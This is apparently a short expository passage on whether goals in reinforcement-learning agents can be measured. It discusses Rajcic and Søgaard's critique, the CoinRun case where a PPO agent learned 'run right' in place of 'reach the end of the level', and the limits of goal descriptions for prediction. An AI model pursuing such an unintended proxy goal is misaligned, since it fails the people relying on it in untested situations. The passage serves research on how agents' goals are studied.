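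In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goals cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour fits all three. One paper they criticise, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), measures how well a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it is maximising some quantity. They object that the result depends on how the researcher describes the agent, the goal and the surroundings.

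In the PPO experiments, more than one goal could fit the same behaviour. "Reach the end of the level" and "run right" both described the CoinRun policy until the researchers made the wall permeable. An apparent preference for yellow was partly a preference for one colour channel. The word "goal" may also suggest planning that the agent doesn't do. *Searching for Goals*, a study of a small agent in a toy world, found reflexes that researchers could partly redirect to other targets, but no long-range reasoning that they could redirect in the same way.

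These objections count against treating a goal as one definite thing inside the network, but describing an agent by its goal still helps predict its behaviour. From the description "this agent runs right", we can correctly predict that it will miss a coin in the middle of the level, which we could not tell from its training score. The reliability of the prediction depends on the range of levels tested, and training with PPO from a new random seed can produce an agent for which it fails.
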